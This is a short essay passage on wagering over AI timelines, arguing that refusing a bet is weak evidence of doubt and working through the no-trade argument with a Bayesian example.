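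Refusing a bet is often weak evidence that someone doubts their own forecast. Grilo suspects that people turn down his bets on AI timelines because they don't really believe in short ones, but someone who gave superintelligence a 60% chance could reasonably expect to lose money under his Metaculus terms. Caplan wrote in 2026 that he had never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, which he thought pessimists obviously should do. But a person who gives extinction by 2030 a 50% chance also sees a 50% chance of living with the debt, and few banks lend large sums without security. People who feared nuclear war mostly didn't run up debts either. Refusal is stronger evidence when the sceptic lets the other side rewrite the terms and still gets no offer.

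The no-trade argument is harder to answer, because it applies even when the money, terms and motives are all in order. Suppose a sceptic gives a milestone a 10% chance and offers anyone a bet against it at a break-even probability of 15%. Enthusiasts will accept half the time, whether or not the milestone is coming. If it is coming, there is also a 50% chance that someone inside an AI company knows this and accepts. The chance of finding a taker is then 75% if the milestone is coming and 50% if it isn't, so once somebody accepts, the sceptic should raise his probability to

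(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 14%.

His expected profit has almost disappeared, and at a break-even probability of 13% he should have withdrawn the offer.

The sceptic learns less from an opponent's acceptance if he already knows and has rejected the opponent's arguments. He should worry more when a stranger accepts at once, or when the bet concerns something inside a company where the stranger works. Grilo had little reason to worry about this, since Colbourn had been using X to offer much the same bet for about a year and had explained why he wanted the money.
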